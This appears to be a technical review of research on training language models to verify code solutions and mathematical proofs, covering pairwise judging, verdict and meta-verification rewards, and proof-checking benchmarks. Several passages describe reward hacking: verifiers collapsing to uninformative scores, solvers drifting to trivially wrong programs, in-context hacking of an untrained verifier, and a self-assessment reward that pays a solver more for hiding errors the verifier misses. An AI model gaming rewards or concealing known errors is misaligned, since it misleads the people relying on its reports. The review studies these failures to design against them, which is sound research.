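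### Comparing solutions in pairs

In *V₁* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), the verifier reads two solutions to the same problem and rates each from 1 to 10.

They argue that ratings given to one solution at a time are poorly calibrated because the model has nothing to compare the solution with. On one programming problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave 12 of its 16 solutions a 10, and the one it selected was too slow for large inputs. On another, the only correct solution got an 8 and a wrong one got a 10. Rating the solutions in pairs led to a correct choice on both problems.

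Singh and colleagues also give a statistical reason, though it is less convincing than the crowding of ratings at 10. In the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, solution $i$ beats solution $j$ with probability $\sigma(u_i-u_j)$, where $u$ is a solution's hidden quality. Adding the same constant to every $u$ leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix an absolute scale. But correctness labels do supply an absolute scale, the probability that a solution is right, and Damani and colleagues trained models to state this probability fairly well on familiar tasks.

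With 16 solutions there are 120 possible pairs, so Singh and colleagues run a tournament with only 16 to 48 comparisons. If a pair gets ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the comparison has the weight

$$w_{ij}=\max\!\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\,\tau\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a small minimum. A solution's score $\mu_i$ is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half. If it wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 6 to 7, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11 and its score is 0.67/0.78 = 0.86. Counting wins equally would give 0.5.

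The tournament's first phase pairs solutions at random until each has played, then matches those with too few comparisons against opponents with similar scores. The second phase repeatedly sorts the solutions by score and pairs close neighbours that haven't met, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. Close contests are the most informative because the outcome of a lopsided one is fairly predictable. In a test with GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, this schedule reached 76.3% on recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, against 72.5% for random pairs.

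Pairwise judging also beat single ratings, even without training. With 16 solutions per problem, GPT-OSS-20B rose from 66.1% to 73.3% on CodeContests programming problems, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 39.4% to 46.1%. The gains weren't due to extra computation, since with 64 model calls in total for solving and judging, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on programming with pairs and 33% with single ratings.

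A ranking can't reveal that all 16 solutions are wrong, however.

### The pairwise reward and its safeguards

Singh and colleagues then train a model to solve and to judge in pairs. The objective is the same weighted sum as before. The verdict reward converts the two ratings to scores $v_A$ and $v_B$ between 0 and 1 and compares them with the correctness labels $y_A$ and $y_B$, which are 1 or 0:

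$$r_{\text{verdict}}=\frac12\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}}\mathbb{1}\big(|v_i-y_i|\le0.2\big)\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big).$$

A model that scores a correct solution at 0.9 and a wrong one at 0.1 receives a reward of 0.9. If it scores both at 0.5, it receives no reward, because neither score is within 0.2 of its label.

Singh and colleagues report that without that threshold, the verifier settled on 0.5 for everything. They describe this as a safe bet, which is not quite accurate. If a solution is right with probability $p$, a score of $v$ would earn $(1-p)+(2p-1)v$ on average, so an extreme score is best unless $p$ is exactly one half, in which case every score earns the same. A score of 0.5 therefore never beats all the others, but a verifier that can't yet tell right from wrong loses nothing by giving it and has little incentive to change. With the threshold, the verifier earns a reward only if it commits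 to a judgment.

Even with the threshold, the best score for a solution with a 60% chance of being right is 1, so the scores aren't calibrated probabilities. The tournament nevertheless treats a large difference in ratings as a sign of confidence.

As a second safeguard, Singh and colleagues train the verifier only on pairs with at least one correct solution, so if the solver produces nothing correct, the verifier gets no pairs and no reward. When they allowed pairs of two wrong solutions, the solver could drift towards empty or trivially wrong programs. These are very easy to reject, so the verdict reward is high while the solver gets worse.

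How the drift starts is less clear, because the verdict reward doesn't directly update the solver's responses and can affect them only through the shared weights. GRPO may then make recovery hard, since the solver gets no signal from a group in which every solution is wrong, while the verifier would still receive rewards.

Under this rule, at least half of the solutions in the training pairs are correct, and the verifier is never trained to reject both solutions in a pair. This is harmless for choosing the best of several solutions, but it prepares the verifier poorly for problems that the solver always fails.

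Singh and colleagues used 24,000 programming problems to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct both to solve problems and to compare pairs of solutions. They compared it with a version trained to rate single solutions. With 16 solutions per problem, the pairwise model scored 53.9% on one LiveCodeBench set and the single-rating model scored 47.4%. The pairwise model also led by 6.8 and 7.3 points on two other test sets. Each model judged solutions the way it was trained to, so these gaps combine the benefits of pairwise training and of using pairs at test time. For a fairer test of the training, the researchers ran the same pairwise tournament with a model trained only to solve problems. The jointly trained model still scored higher on every test set, by 3.6 points on one.

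### The effect on solving

Joint training also made models slightly better solvers. The table compares the first answers of models given joint training with those of models trained from the same starting point by reinforcement learning on solving alone. Figures for multiple benchmarks are averages.

| Method | Starting model | Mathematics benchmarks | Solving only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | 24.0% | 24.4% |
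| RISE | Qwen2.5-3B | 5 | 32.5% | 33.5% |
| RISE | Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 41.7% | 42.9% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5 | 43.0% | 43.8% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5 | 52.9% | 56.6% |
| PAG | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1 | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| PAG | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 32.4% | 35.1% |
| PAG | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4 | 34.7% | 36.3% |

Most of the eight differences are small enough to be noise individually, but all favour joint training. For PAG, some of the gain comes from practising a second attempt. Models trained to revise every time, without any verdicts, reached 62.1%, 33.3% and 35.8% on their first answers.

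These comparisons don't hold computation fixed. RISE adds one critique for every eight solutions, and PAG adds a verdict and sometimes a second solution. Singh and colleagues did match the number of responses. Their baseline wrote eight solutions per problem, while the joint model wrote four solutions and four verdicts. The joint model's single-attempt accuracy was higher by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two LiveCodeBench sets and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. The baseline didn't improve when it was trained longer with fewer solutions per problem. This is the best evidence that practicing verdicts can improve solving more than the solving practice it replaces, though it comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model and only covers programming.

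### The missing comparison with a separate verifier

None of these experiments compares a jointly trained model with a separate verifier that had the same training. Liu and colleagues found that RISE models judged their own solutions more accurately than GPT-4o or the separate scoring model Math-Shepherd-7B did. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also used ready-made verifiers for comparison. None of these verifiers had trained on the solver's latest solutions, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of training on those solutions.

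Singh and colleagues' budget suggests a way to compare joint training with separate training. One could start with two copies of one base model. For each problem, the first copy would write four solutions and the second would write four verdicts on them, and each copy would be trained only on its own task. This would take as many responses as joint training and twice the memory. One could then compare false acceptances and false rejections on the same set of solutions, and check whether the solver does worse without practice at giving verdicts.

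The closest existing evidence slightly favours using two models. In mathematics, Damani and colleagues' separate classifiers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did. But the classifiers required a second training run, so the training budgets weren't equal.

In one careful experiment, joint training beat solving-only training at equal compute, but nobody has shown that it makes a better verifier than separate training does. Its only certain advantage over a separate verifier is that it needs just one model in memory. *LaSeR* (2025) disputes its efficiency, arguing that separate verifiers and joint training both waste computation.

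## Teaching the verifier to find the error

A verdict reward does not depend on the quality of the critique, so a verifier can earn it by calling a wrong solution "incorrect" for a bad reason. The verdict is enough to discard a wrong solution, but revising one requires knowing what to change. Poor critiques may be one reason why Jiang and colleagues' model repaired so few of the solutions it had rightly rejected.

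Wu and Raghunathan give an example from Qwen3-8B. A watch that loses 2½ minutes a day is set correctly at 1 p.m. on March 15, and the task is to find how many minutes to add when it shows 9 a.m. on March 21. The watch has advanced 140 hours, but because it runs slow, slightly more than 140 hours have passed. The right correction is 336/23 minutes, or about 14.61. The solver's answer corresponds to 175/12 minutes, or about 14.58, which comes from treating the 140 hours as real time.

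The untrained verifier was right to label this solution incorrect. But its critique first listed an error in the elapsed time and another in the treatment of the loss, then retracted both and concluded that "the final answer is actually correct". A reward based only on the verdict would give this critique the maximum score, even though it ends up identifying no error for the solver to fix.

### A teacher that has seen the solution

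Wu and Raghunathan's remedy, self-trained verification, relies on a fact that Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues had already used when they had Gemini write critiques: a model finds errors much more easily with a reference solution in front of it. The teacher and the student start as the same model. The teacher's prompt contains the reference, and the student's doesn't. One round of training goes like this:

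1. The solver writes a solution $y$ to problem $x$.
2. The student reads both and writes $v$, a critique that includes a verdict.
3. The teacher reads the problem, the solution and the reference $y^*$. It then goes through the student's critique and computes, at each token, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token.
4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. It also rewards the student if the verdict matches the correctness label.

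Steps 2 to 4, without the verdict reward, are known as on-policy distillation. In its usual form, combined with a verdict reward, the student maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y)}\Big[r_{\text{verdict}}(x,y,v)-\beta\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y,v_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y,y^*,v_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $v_{<t}$ is the critique up to token $t$, and $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the two goals. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

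Suppose that the student's critique of the watch solution has got as far as "The elapsed time of 140 hours is". The student gives "wrong" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4. The teacher, whose reference also uses 140 hours, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented.) The divergence at this token is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.1}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.9}\approx0.75,$$

and training reduces it by making "wrong" less likely at this point. A verdict reward can't make this correction if the critique reaches the right verdict either way.

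The verdict reward is still useful because the teacher can assign high probability to a plausible but wrong critique, even when given the reference. The reward ties the verdict to the correctness label, regardless of the teacher's probabilities.

### Why imitation failed here

Wu and Raghunathan fine-tuned the student on critiques written by the teacher and got no gain. Two features of on-policy distillation probably explain why it works better.

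One advantage of on-policy distillation is that the teacher corrects critiques the student wrote itself, including their mistakes. A student that imitates finished critiques is only trained to continue the teacher's sentences. When it writes its own critique, it soon makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made, and it hasn't been trained to continue from there.

The other problem is that the teacher has information the student lacks. A critique written with the reference in view may simply state that a length should be 12, and a student trained on it learns to make such claims without being able to work them out, much as Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues' verifier filled in its own "Expected Answer". On-policy distillation doesn't remove this problem, since the teacher still scores each token with the reference in view. But the student only gets feedback on text it might have written itself,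 and the divergence penalises it for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, not for failing to write everything the teacher could.

Imitation did work for Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, but they trained their verifier on grade-school problems, where it could often have found the error unaided, and they used it to rank solutions, not to guide revisions. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another imitation method, in which a model writes critiques with the help of reference solutions, validates them and trains on those that pass. Stricter selection of critiques might also have helped on hard problems, though it wouldn't give the student the teacher's knowledge.

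The reference appears to be a full worked solution, at least in mathematics. Wu and Raghunathan call it a "reference solution", and one of the methods they compare with theirs puts the start of a reference into the solver's prompt, which would make no sense if the reference were only a number. The test problems come from DAPO-Math-17K, which supplies only an integer answer for each problem, so any worked solutions to its problems must have come from elsewhere. It would be useful to know whether the final answer alone is enough for the teacher, because answer keys are much easier to find than worked solutions. A teacher given only the answer could still detect that a solution was wrong, but it would have to find the error without a worked solution to help.

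### Results on hard problems

For the tests, Wu and Raghunathan chose mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B nearly always gets wrong. Its measured success rate was zero on the Hardest group and above zero but below 20% on the Hard group. Each group has about 150 problems. The solver writes a solution, the verifier accepts or criticises it, and the solver revises it if it was criticised. This repeats for up to 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan ran the whole process 32 times independently on each problem.

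The solver's final accuracy was up to twice as high with the trained verifier as with an untrained one. With the trained verifier, the solver outperformed Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, working without a verifier. Training the verifier on verdicts alone helped only marginally, as did rewarding it for critiques that a stronger model approved of, a stand-in for meta-verification.

This doesn't contradict the large gains Shi and Jin got from verdict training, because they measured verdict accuracy, not how well the solver could use the criticism. The verifier also learns little from a verdict reward on problems this hard, since it can get almost the full reward by rejecting every solution.

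Wu and Raghunathan have good evidence that training a verifier mostly on wrong solutions does more than make it reject more often. They controlled for rejection rate by comparing the trained and untrained verifiers at thresholds where both accepted the same share of solutions. The trained verifier's precision was three to five times higher.

Over many rounds, the untrained verifier's scores kept rising while accuracy stayed flat, because the solver was finding wrong solutions that looked more and more convincing. Wu and Raghunathan call this in-context reward hacking because it happens without any change to the model's weights. With the trained verifier, higher scores meant higher accuracy, and precision rose from round to round.

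To separate the value of the criticism from that of the verdict, they replaced every verdict with the true correctness label and varied only the criticism. On the Hard group, the untrained verifier's criticism added 5.2 points over telling the solver only whether it was right, and the trained verifier's criticism added another 3.2. The untrained verifier's criticism was therefore useful even though it was muddled, and training made it more useful.

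The trained verifier's critiques are still far from perfect. On the watch problem, it labels 140 hours incorrect and then gives 140 hours as the correct figure. But it adds that the correction should depend on the actual elapsed time, which is close to identifying the real error. It does better on a problem about a sequence that starts with the numbers 1 to 2020 and continues with each term equal to the average of the previous 2020. The solver assumes that the limit is the plain average of the starting numbers, and the untrained verifier accepts this. The trained verifier rejects the solution and correctly identifies that assumption as the error, but it doesn't explain that later starting terms should get more weight.

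When both methods used the same number of solutions, the loop also beat drawing fresh solutions and keeping one the verifier accepted, except with a solver that standard reinforcement learning had trained only on first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan explain that this solver had never learned to use feedback. The trained verifier helped both methods with all three solvers they tried.

### Smaller verifiers, and science

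The verifier can be smaller than the solver. With the same training, a 4-billion-parameter verifier guided the 8-billion-parameter solver about as well as an 8-billion-parameter verifier, and a trained 1.7-billion-parameter verifier matched the untrained 8-billion-parameter one. This weakens the memory argument for using one model as both solver and verifier, since adding a 4-billion-parameter verifier to the solver increases the memory needed by only half.

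Training the verifier raised the solver's final accuracy on questions from SciKnowEval, which covers biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. Accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21.0% on the Hardest group and from 11.4% to 42.4% on the Hard group. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a far larger model, scored 8.0% and 23.6% respectively without verification.

The format of the questions may explain much of this gain. *SciKnowEval* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 75% of the questions in the collection are multiple choice and another 7% are true-or-false. Wu and Raghunathan don't say which types they used. If a question has four options and the solver always picks the same wrong one, a correct rejection leaves three, so a random guess has a one in three chance of being right. On a true-or-false question, the rejection reveals the answer. A verifier could therefore produce a gain of this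 size through better verdicts alone, without explaining anything. The mathematics results are better evidence that the criticism helps, because the answers are integers and ruling one out leaves many other possibilities.

The comparison with the larger model is also less impressive than it looks. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token, so each token takes roughly three times as much computation as one from the small model. But the large model answered once, while a full chain of 20 rounds contains 21 solutions and 20 critiques.

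The science results don't show that the skill transfers between subjects, because Wu and Raghunathan applied the whole training method to science questions, with references, instead of reusing the mathematics verifier. They leave code, open-ended reasoning and larger models to future work.

### Training the solver inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then used their trained verifier to train the solver, a method they call verifier-in-the-loop training. The solver writes a solution, gets criticism from the verifier, revises, and receives a reward if its final solution is correct. The verifier stays frozen, which avoids the incentive that led Jiang and colleagues' verifier to reject everything.

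Training started from a copy of Qwen3-8B that had already been trained with standard reinforcement learning until it stopped improving. The table shows accuracy on hard mathematics problems for the first attempt and after 20 rounds of criticism and revision.

| Solver training | Uses references | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until it stopped improving | No | 23.7% | 30.4% |
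| In the loop, with self-verification | No | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Part of a reference in the solver's prompt | Yes | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier | Yes | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Practice at using criticism improved the result after 20 rounds, as expected. First attempts also improved, from 23.7% to 31.2%, which is more interesting because the solver gets no help from a verifier on those attempts. Extra computation doesn't explain this gain, since continuing standard training for the same amount of computation closed none of the gap.

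A likely reason is that the loop lets the solver learn from problems that are otherwise too hard. GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts unless at least one succeeds. If the solver has a 2% chance of solving a problem, a group of eight attempts contains a success only 15% of the time. If criticism raises the solver's chance to 10%, the group contains a success 57% of the time. Putting part of a reference into the prompt also makes success more likely, and it produced a similar gain on first attempts.

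Most of that gain doesn't depend on the trained verifier. Loop training with self-verification raised first-attempt accuracy to 29.8%, accounting for 6.1 of the 7.5 points. Wu and Raghunathan say this version uses no oracle anywhere, meaning no reference solutions, but its reward still requires an automatic checker to mark the final answers.

The trained verifier makes a larger difference after 20 rounds, when its solver leads the self-verifying one by 3.9 points. The two systems differ in both training and testing, so this lead alone doesn't show which difference matters. But the trained verifier also substantially improved the final accuracy of the solver that had only standard training, so at least part of its benefit must come from better verification at test time. Training the solver in a loop with its own criticism therefore looks like the better first step for someone who has answer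 keys but no worked solutions. Worked solutions become worth collecting if the verifier will also run alongside the solver in use.

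## Proofs, where there is no answer to match

Most of the experiments so far took correctness labels from an answer key or a test suite, but a proof has no final answer to match. If a problem asks for a proof that $n^2+n$ is even for every whole number $n$, the conclusion is already given, and the verifier has to judge whether the argument establishes it. A model might check the numbers from 1 to 10 and then generalize to all $n$. Its calculations and conclusion would be correct, but it wouldn't have proved the claim for any number above 10. A valid proof could use the fact that $n^2+n=n(n+1)$ is the product of two consecutive numbers, one of which is always even.

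*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of pattern-matching among the common failings of model-written proofs, along with circular arguments and invented theorems. A single bad step can invalidate a proof, so the labeler has to read all of it and usually has to be an expert. Proofs are therefore the first real test of whether trained verification works without answer matching, though a fairly easy one, since experts mostly agree on whether an argument is valid.

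A proof assistant such as Lean can check a proof mechanically, but only after someone translates it into a formal language, which takes expert work. *LeanPRM* (2026) avoids this translation for training data by having a model write each proof in both prose and Lean, then using Lean to label the steps of the prose version. Training on 10,634 such proofs raised a 4-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy on individual steps from 48.2% to 74.7%. The labels are reliable only if the two versions match. The system in *LeanSide* (2026), which checks prose proofs through Lean, reported an error in 11 of 56 proofs that experts considered fully correct.

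### Scores, and invented errors

The Chinese company DeepSeek instead trained a verifier to read the prose directly. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, took 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and refine them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of these proofs:

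- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof;
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details;
- 0 for a fatal error or a critical gap.

The verifier sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists any errors and then gives its own score $s'$. If the experts' score is $s$, the verifier earns

$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|,$$

or nothing if its response isn't in the required format. For a fatally flawed proof, it earns 1 by giving a score of 0, 0.5 by giving 0.5, and nothing by giving 1.

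As with a plain verdict reward, the verifier's reasons don't affect its reward, so it can score a fatally flawed proof 0 because of an error that isn't there and still get the full reward.

Shao and colleagues' remedy is meta-verification, a second check on whether the reported errors exist and justify the score. They had experts score a set of the verifier's analyses, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct score justified by invented errors could receive no reward.

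The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier had been trained to raise those ratings, so they would probably have risen somewhat even if the analyses had only become better at passing the meta-verifier's check. Expert ratings of the analyses before and after this training would be better evidence, but Shao and colleagues don't report any.

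Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, compared the two kinds of reward using expert labels. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge university-level proofs, with a meta-verifier that could see an expert's notes on each proof. When they rewarded only the verdict, the verifier accepted 32.7% of flawed proofs. Rewarding the analysis as well reduced this to 27.9%, with little change in the share of valid proofs it accepted. This favours meta-verification, but the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference is fewer than five proofs.

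### Paying the solver to admit its errors

Shao and colleagues next trained a solver, using the verifier's score for each proof as the reward. The solver could improve a proof when given the errors the verifier had found. But when it had to write and analyse a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even if the verifier easily found errors.

They therefore added a reward for self-assessment. The solver writes a proof followed by an analysis in the verifier's format, ending with a score $s'$ for its own work. The verifier scores the proof $s$ and gives the analysis a meta-verification score $m$. The solver earns

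$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

again with nothing for a badly formatted response. The table shows the reward when $m=1$, which is the most the solver can earn in each case.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver claims 1 | Solver claims 0.5 | Solver claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A solver that admits a fatal flaw in its proof gets a reward of 0.24, while one that claims the same proof is perfect gets 0. If the flaw is minor, the solver gets 0.62 for admitting it and at most 0.50 for claiming the proof is perfect. Fixing a flaw earns more than admitting it, so the solver does best when it finds and fixes errors before it finishes. It also can't raise its reward by writing a hopeless proof and admitting that it is hopeless, which is the strategy that Damani and colleagues' correctness term prevents.

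As with plain verdicts, though, a model can claim a perfect score without being very confident. If the verifier will score a proof either 1 or 0, claiming 1 earns the highest expected reward whenever 1 is more likely than 0.

The reward also defines honesty as agreement with the verifier. If the solver finds an error that the verifier misses, the solver receives a reward of 1.00 if it does not report the error and at most 0.88 if it does.

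DeepSeek alternated between training a model to judge proofs and training it to write them. In each round, the solver started from the weights of the newly trained verifier. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that already combined both skills. The final model writes and judges proofs by itself.

### Labels without experts

As the solver improves, its errors become subtler and experts need longer to find them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling as follows:

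1. The verifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. Each analysis that reports errors goes through $m$ meta-verifications, and it counts as valid if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If at least $k$ of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis reports a valid error, the label is 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

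Suppose $n$ is 8 and $k$ is 2. Six analyses find nothing wrong, and two report a fatal error and give a score of 0. If meta-verification confirms both, the label is 0, even though most of the analyses missed the error. If it confirms only one, the proof gets no automatic label. If it confirms neither, the label is 1.

This procedure works if at least a few analyses find each real error, and if confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced human labels entirely. It fails when every analysis misses an error, because the proof then gets a label of 1 and training teaches the verifier to accept that kind of error. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but they don't give a figure.

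Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, do give one for a simpler procedure. Three models judge each proof five times in total, and the proof is kept only if all five judgments agree. People then check a small sample from each combination of problem source, writing method and solver, and discard the whole combination if too many labels look wrong. The labels in the remaining combinations agreed with human judgment 94.3% of the time. That figure is probably a little high, because the same checks decided which combinations were kept. The unanimity rule also removes the proofs that are hardest for models to judge.

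Even so, training on about 20,000 of these examples raised a 32-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on 238 human-labelled proofs. Accepting every proof would have scored 59%. Yang, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, and found that this could reinforce broken reasoning, such as looping or repeated phrases, when it ended in the right verdict. Training often collapsed within 5 to 10 steps of such text appearing. They had another model screen for this text and withheld the reward when it was found. Unlike meta-verification, this screening doesn't check whether the reported errors are real.

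### What the contest results show

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 runs a long search. It starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. For each of the 64 best proofs, it picks eight analyses, preferring those that report errors, and uses each analysis to write a revised proof. The search runs for up to 16 rounds but stops as soon as a proof passes all 64 checks.

Experts graded the best proof for each problem and gave full marks on five of six from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These grades are good evidence that the whole system can write valid proofs of hard results.

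These results are weaker evidence about false acceptance. All 20 fully solved problems had proofs that passed the 64 checks. On the other four, the model typically identified real faults in its own proofs, which is encouraging, but four problems is a small sample.

Other results in the same work use DeepSeek's own verifier as the grader. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the verifier's scores in every category of a set of 91 problems. The comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2 because, unlike the other models, it was trained to satisfy this line of verifiers. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO, the verifier's scores rose as the solver revised its proofs, and the proofs that the solver rated highest also scored well. This shows that the solver's self-assessments agree with the verifier's scores, but both could be wrong.

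### Agreement with human graders

Kong and colleagues measured how often general-purpose models accept flawed proofs. Their test set has 888 model-written proofs of university-level results, each with an expert's verdict and notes. The table shows four of the 11 models they tested. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the model's reasons match the expert's.

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
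|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

These rates would be lower for a typical flawed proof, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a verifier had given inconsistent verdicts. Still, GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs but gave the right reason for only 55.1% of them, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had faulty or incomplete reasons. It was also too strict in 94 of its 95 rejections of valid proofs, treating things like conventional omissions or harmless notation as real errors.

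Models do better at checking proofs of Olympiad problems. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) scored models by averaging the share of correct proofs they accepted and the share of wrong proofs they rejected. Over three sets of human-graded proofs, this average ranged from 76.6% for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results depended heavily on the prompt, and one strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's result by 27.3 points.

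Naik and colleagues also found that some verifiers miss errors by repeating the flawed step and approving it. Others silently fill a gap in the proof, then accept the proof as if the solver had filled it. One of their prompts makes use of this gap-filling by asking the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

A reference solution makes the task easier. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave a reference solution to three inexpensive open models and accepted a proof only if all three passed it. On 1,000 Olympiad proofs, this rule agreed with the human pass mark 87.9% of the time, while rejecting every proof would have agreed 65.9% of the time. His figures imply that the rule accepted about 7% of the proofs that human graders had failed. Because failing proofs outnumbered passing ones by about two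 to one, roughly one in seven of the accepted proofs was wrong.

A verifier can often agree with human labels without following the mathematics. On one test set of human-labelled proofs, Mahdavi and colleagues tried a rule that rejects every proof about triangles and accepts any other proof that contains "---". It was right 65.1% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often get geometry wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with dashes.

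Training can reward such cues too. Mahdavi and colleagues used a verdict reward to train a 30-billion-parameter model on human-labelled proofs. On a separate set of competition proofs, its precision rose from 22.9% to 54.0%. They then tested it on problems with numerical answers, where half the solutions it was given had the right answer. Its precision went from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the noise, while the share of right answers it accepted fell from 67.4% to 17.2%. A verifier that had learned to demand sound reasoning would also reject some right answers, but nearly all the answers it accepted should be right. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect their model mainly learned to notice matters of style, such as missing justifications.

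Human labels also contain errors. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reviewed proofs that human graders had marked correct but a verifier had rejected. They judged that Gemini 3 Pro had found a critical error in 8 of 10 such proofs, and GPT-5 in 9 of 20. They considered 18 of 20 objections from a small Qwen model to be nonsense. The published false-rejection rates of strong verifiers may therefore be too high.

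### Letting one objection decide

Huang, Tang and colleagues' main proposal is pessimistic verification, which means checking a proof several times and rejecting it if any check finds an error. A majority vote barely helped in their tests, because most checks miss a subtle error. DeepSeek's requirement that a proof pass all 64 checks is also pessimistic.

Repeating the same check wastes effort on proofs with obvious errors and may still miss details. In the progressive version, the verifier first reads the whole proof, then focuses on each half, then on each quarter, and stops at the first error. Judging by the published scores, up to seven such checks reduced GPT-5-mini's false acceptances on IMO-level proofs from about 34% to 18%. False rejections rose from 8% to 15%, though some of the rejected proofs may contain errors that the human graders missed.

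Kong and colleagues made their verifier stricter with a smaller loss of valid proofs. Their expert-labelled data contained mostly flawed proofs, which made the verifier reject too much, so they had models repair some of those proofs using the experts' corrections and added them as valid examples. With a single check, the resulting verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs and 23.0% of flawed ones. Accepting a proof only if it passed all eight of eight checks lowered these rates to 79.4% and 15.0%. GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the same valid proofs and 20.0% of the flawed ones, so the trained verifier did better on both counts when eight checks were required. However, it had trained on other proofs of the same kind, so this doesn't show that its advantage would carry over to other mathematics.

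Better checking also helped a model write proofs. Huang, Tang and colleagues graded Gemini 3 Pro's solutions to the 2025 IMO by hand. The model scored 13 out of 42 on its own, 17 when it revised its work after 12 identical checks, and 22 with progressive checks, which also used fewer tokens. Each method was run only once on the six problems, so the gap between 17 and 22 could be luck.

### A test with official graders

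NVIDIA entered an open system in the 2026 IMO, where official graders marked its proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) reports a score of 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. The system follows DeepSeek's search method but uses three versions of one 550-billion-parameter model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. One version learned by imitation from about 415,000 examples, more than half of them analyses of proofs. Another was trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs, using DeepSeek's reward without the self-assessment term. These two versions serve as the verifier. Each judges a proof eight times, and the system accepts the proof only if all 16 judgments are favourable.

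The official graders gave full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own average scores implied a total of about 32, and so did the scores from a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Both gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6, so checking with other companies' models didn't expose the mistake. The unanimous rule did better than the averages, ending the search early on exactly the four problems that earned full marks.

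(Some closed models did better still. According to *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, but the grades come from another model's audits, which three past medallists reviewed.)

Moshkov and colleagues also tested stricter and looser rules on 300 proofs from practice problems:

| Favourable judgments required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
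|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

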